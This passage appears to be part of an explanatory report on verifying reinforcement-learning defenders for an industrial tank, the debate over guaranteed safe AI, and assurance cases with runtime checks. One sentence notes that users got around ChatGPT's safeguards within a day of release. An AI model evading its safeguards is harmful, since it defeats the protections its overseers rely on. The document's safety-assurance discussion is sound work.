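Retraining KEEP three times with the same repaired method but different random seeds produced scores between −190 and −317. One trained network's score is therefore a poor guide to the next one's, just as a proof about one network does not apply to another.

Rice and colleagues examined five published comparisons and found that none stated all the information needed to compare its scores with others: the exact trained network, how the testers sampled its decisions, what they scored, and which attacker they used. A designer who claims that a plant's defender is both safe and effective should test the verified network itself against several attackers and report needless resets separately. Their audit covers one simulator and two defenders, so other benchmarks may not have the same faults.

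### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

AI safety researchers more broadly disagree about whether a model can be good enough to support a guarantee. Dalrymple and 16 colleagues propose that AI systems in critical roles should have a quantitative guarantee. They would build it from three components: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

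They argue partly from the limits of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also draw an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which are at least explicit in a model. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but it does not show that an accurate enough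 model exists for any particular system.

Ammann accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach works best where the science is well understood and the behaviour is not chaotic, as in managing an electrical grid, and does not recommend it for chatbots. In a comment on that article, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if the guarantee were real. In a plant, though, the guarantee depends on the model, so monitoring is useful for checking whether the model still holds.

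An engineered plant is one of the more favourable cases. A tank has a known volume, its pumps have a maximum flow, and process engineers have already worked out many of its limits. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues in the same comments that engineers make problems manageable by designing systems that simple models can describe. A plant owner can also change the equipment to fit the model. For example, a narrow section in the inlet pipe can limit how fast the tank fills, whatever the software does. The objection is stronger for the computer network, the staff and the attacker, whose behaviour has no such physical limits.

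Some public funding is also going to engineered systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the *Safeguarded AI* programme, which revised its plans in May 2026 and lists secure software and energy grid balancing among possible areas for demonstrating quantitative guarantees. ARIA (2025) also includes the defence of critical computer systems, such as those behind power grids and water supplies, in protecting the public from AI risks. These are goals, so they do not yet meet Hatfield-Dodds's request for a working demonstration.

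### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every claim. AMLAS-RL is a method for building such cases for reinforcement learning. For the example tank, part of the case might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence before use | Check during operation | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level changes by at most 1 mm per second | Pump and valve data, filling and draining tests | Compare the level with the model every second | Close the inlet and block resets |
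| A reset takes at most 60 seconds | 100 timed resets | Time every reset | Close the inlet and call an operator |
| The level reading is within 20 mm | Sensor calibration | Compare three independent sensors | Block resets and call an operator |
| The verified network is the one installed | Proof record and checksum | Compare checksums at every start | Keep the defender switched off |
| Needless resets are rare | Tests against several attackers | Count resets per day | Require an operator's approval |

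The checks during operation matter because evidence goes out of date. The University of York, which researches safety assurance, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that engineers have validated under particular conditions. Once in use, the vehicle must keep checking whether those conditions hold.

An assurance case also shows how strong the whole argument is. The proof for the tank assumes that every reset finishes within 60 seconds, and the evidence for that limit is 100 timed resets. Even if none of them overran, they show only that the overrun rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. The owner therefore cannot claim that resets are certain to be safe, however rigorous the proof is. More timing tests would strengthen the case, as would a hardware timer that closes the inlet before a slow reset becomes dangerous.

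When the plant changes, the case identifies which evidence to renew. If a contractor installs a larger pump, the engineer has to repeat the filling test and recalculate the limits for starting a reset. The neural network needs a new proof only if those limits change and no separate filter enforces them.
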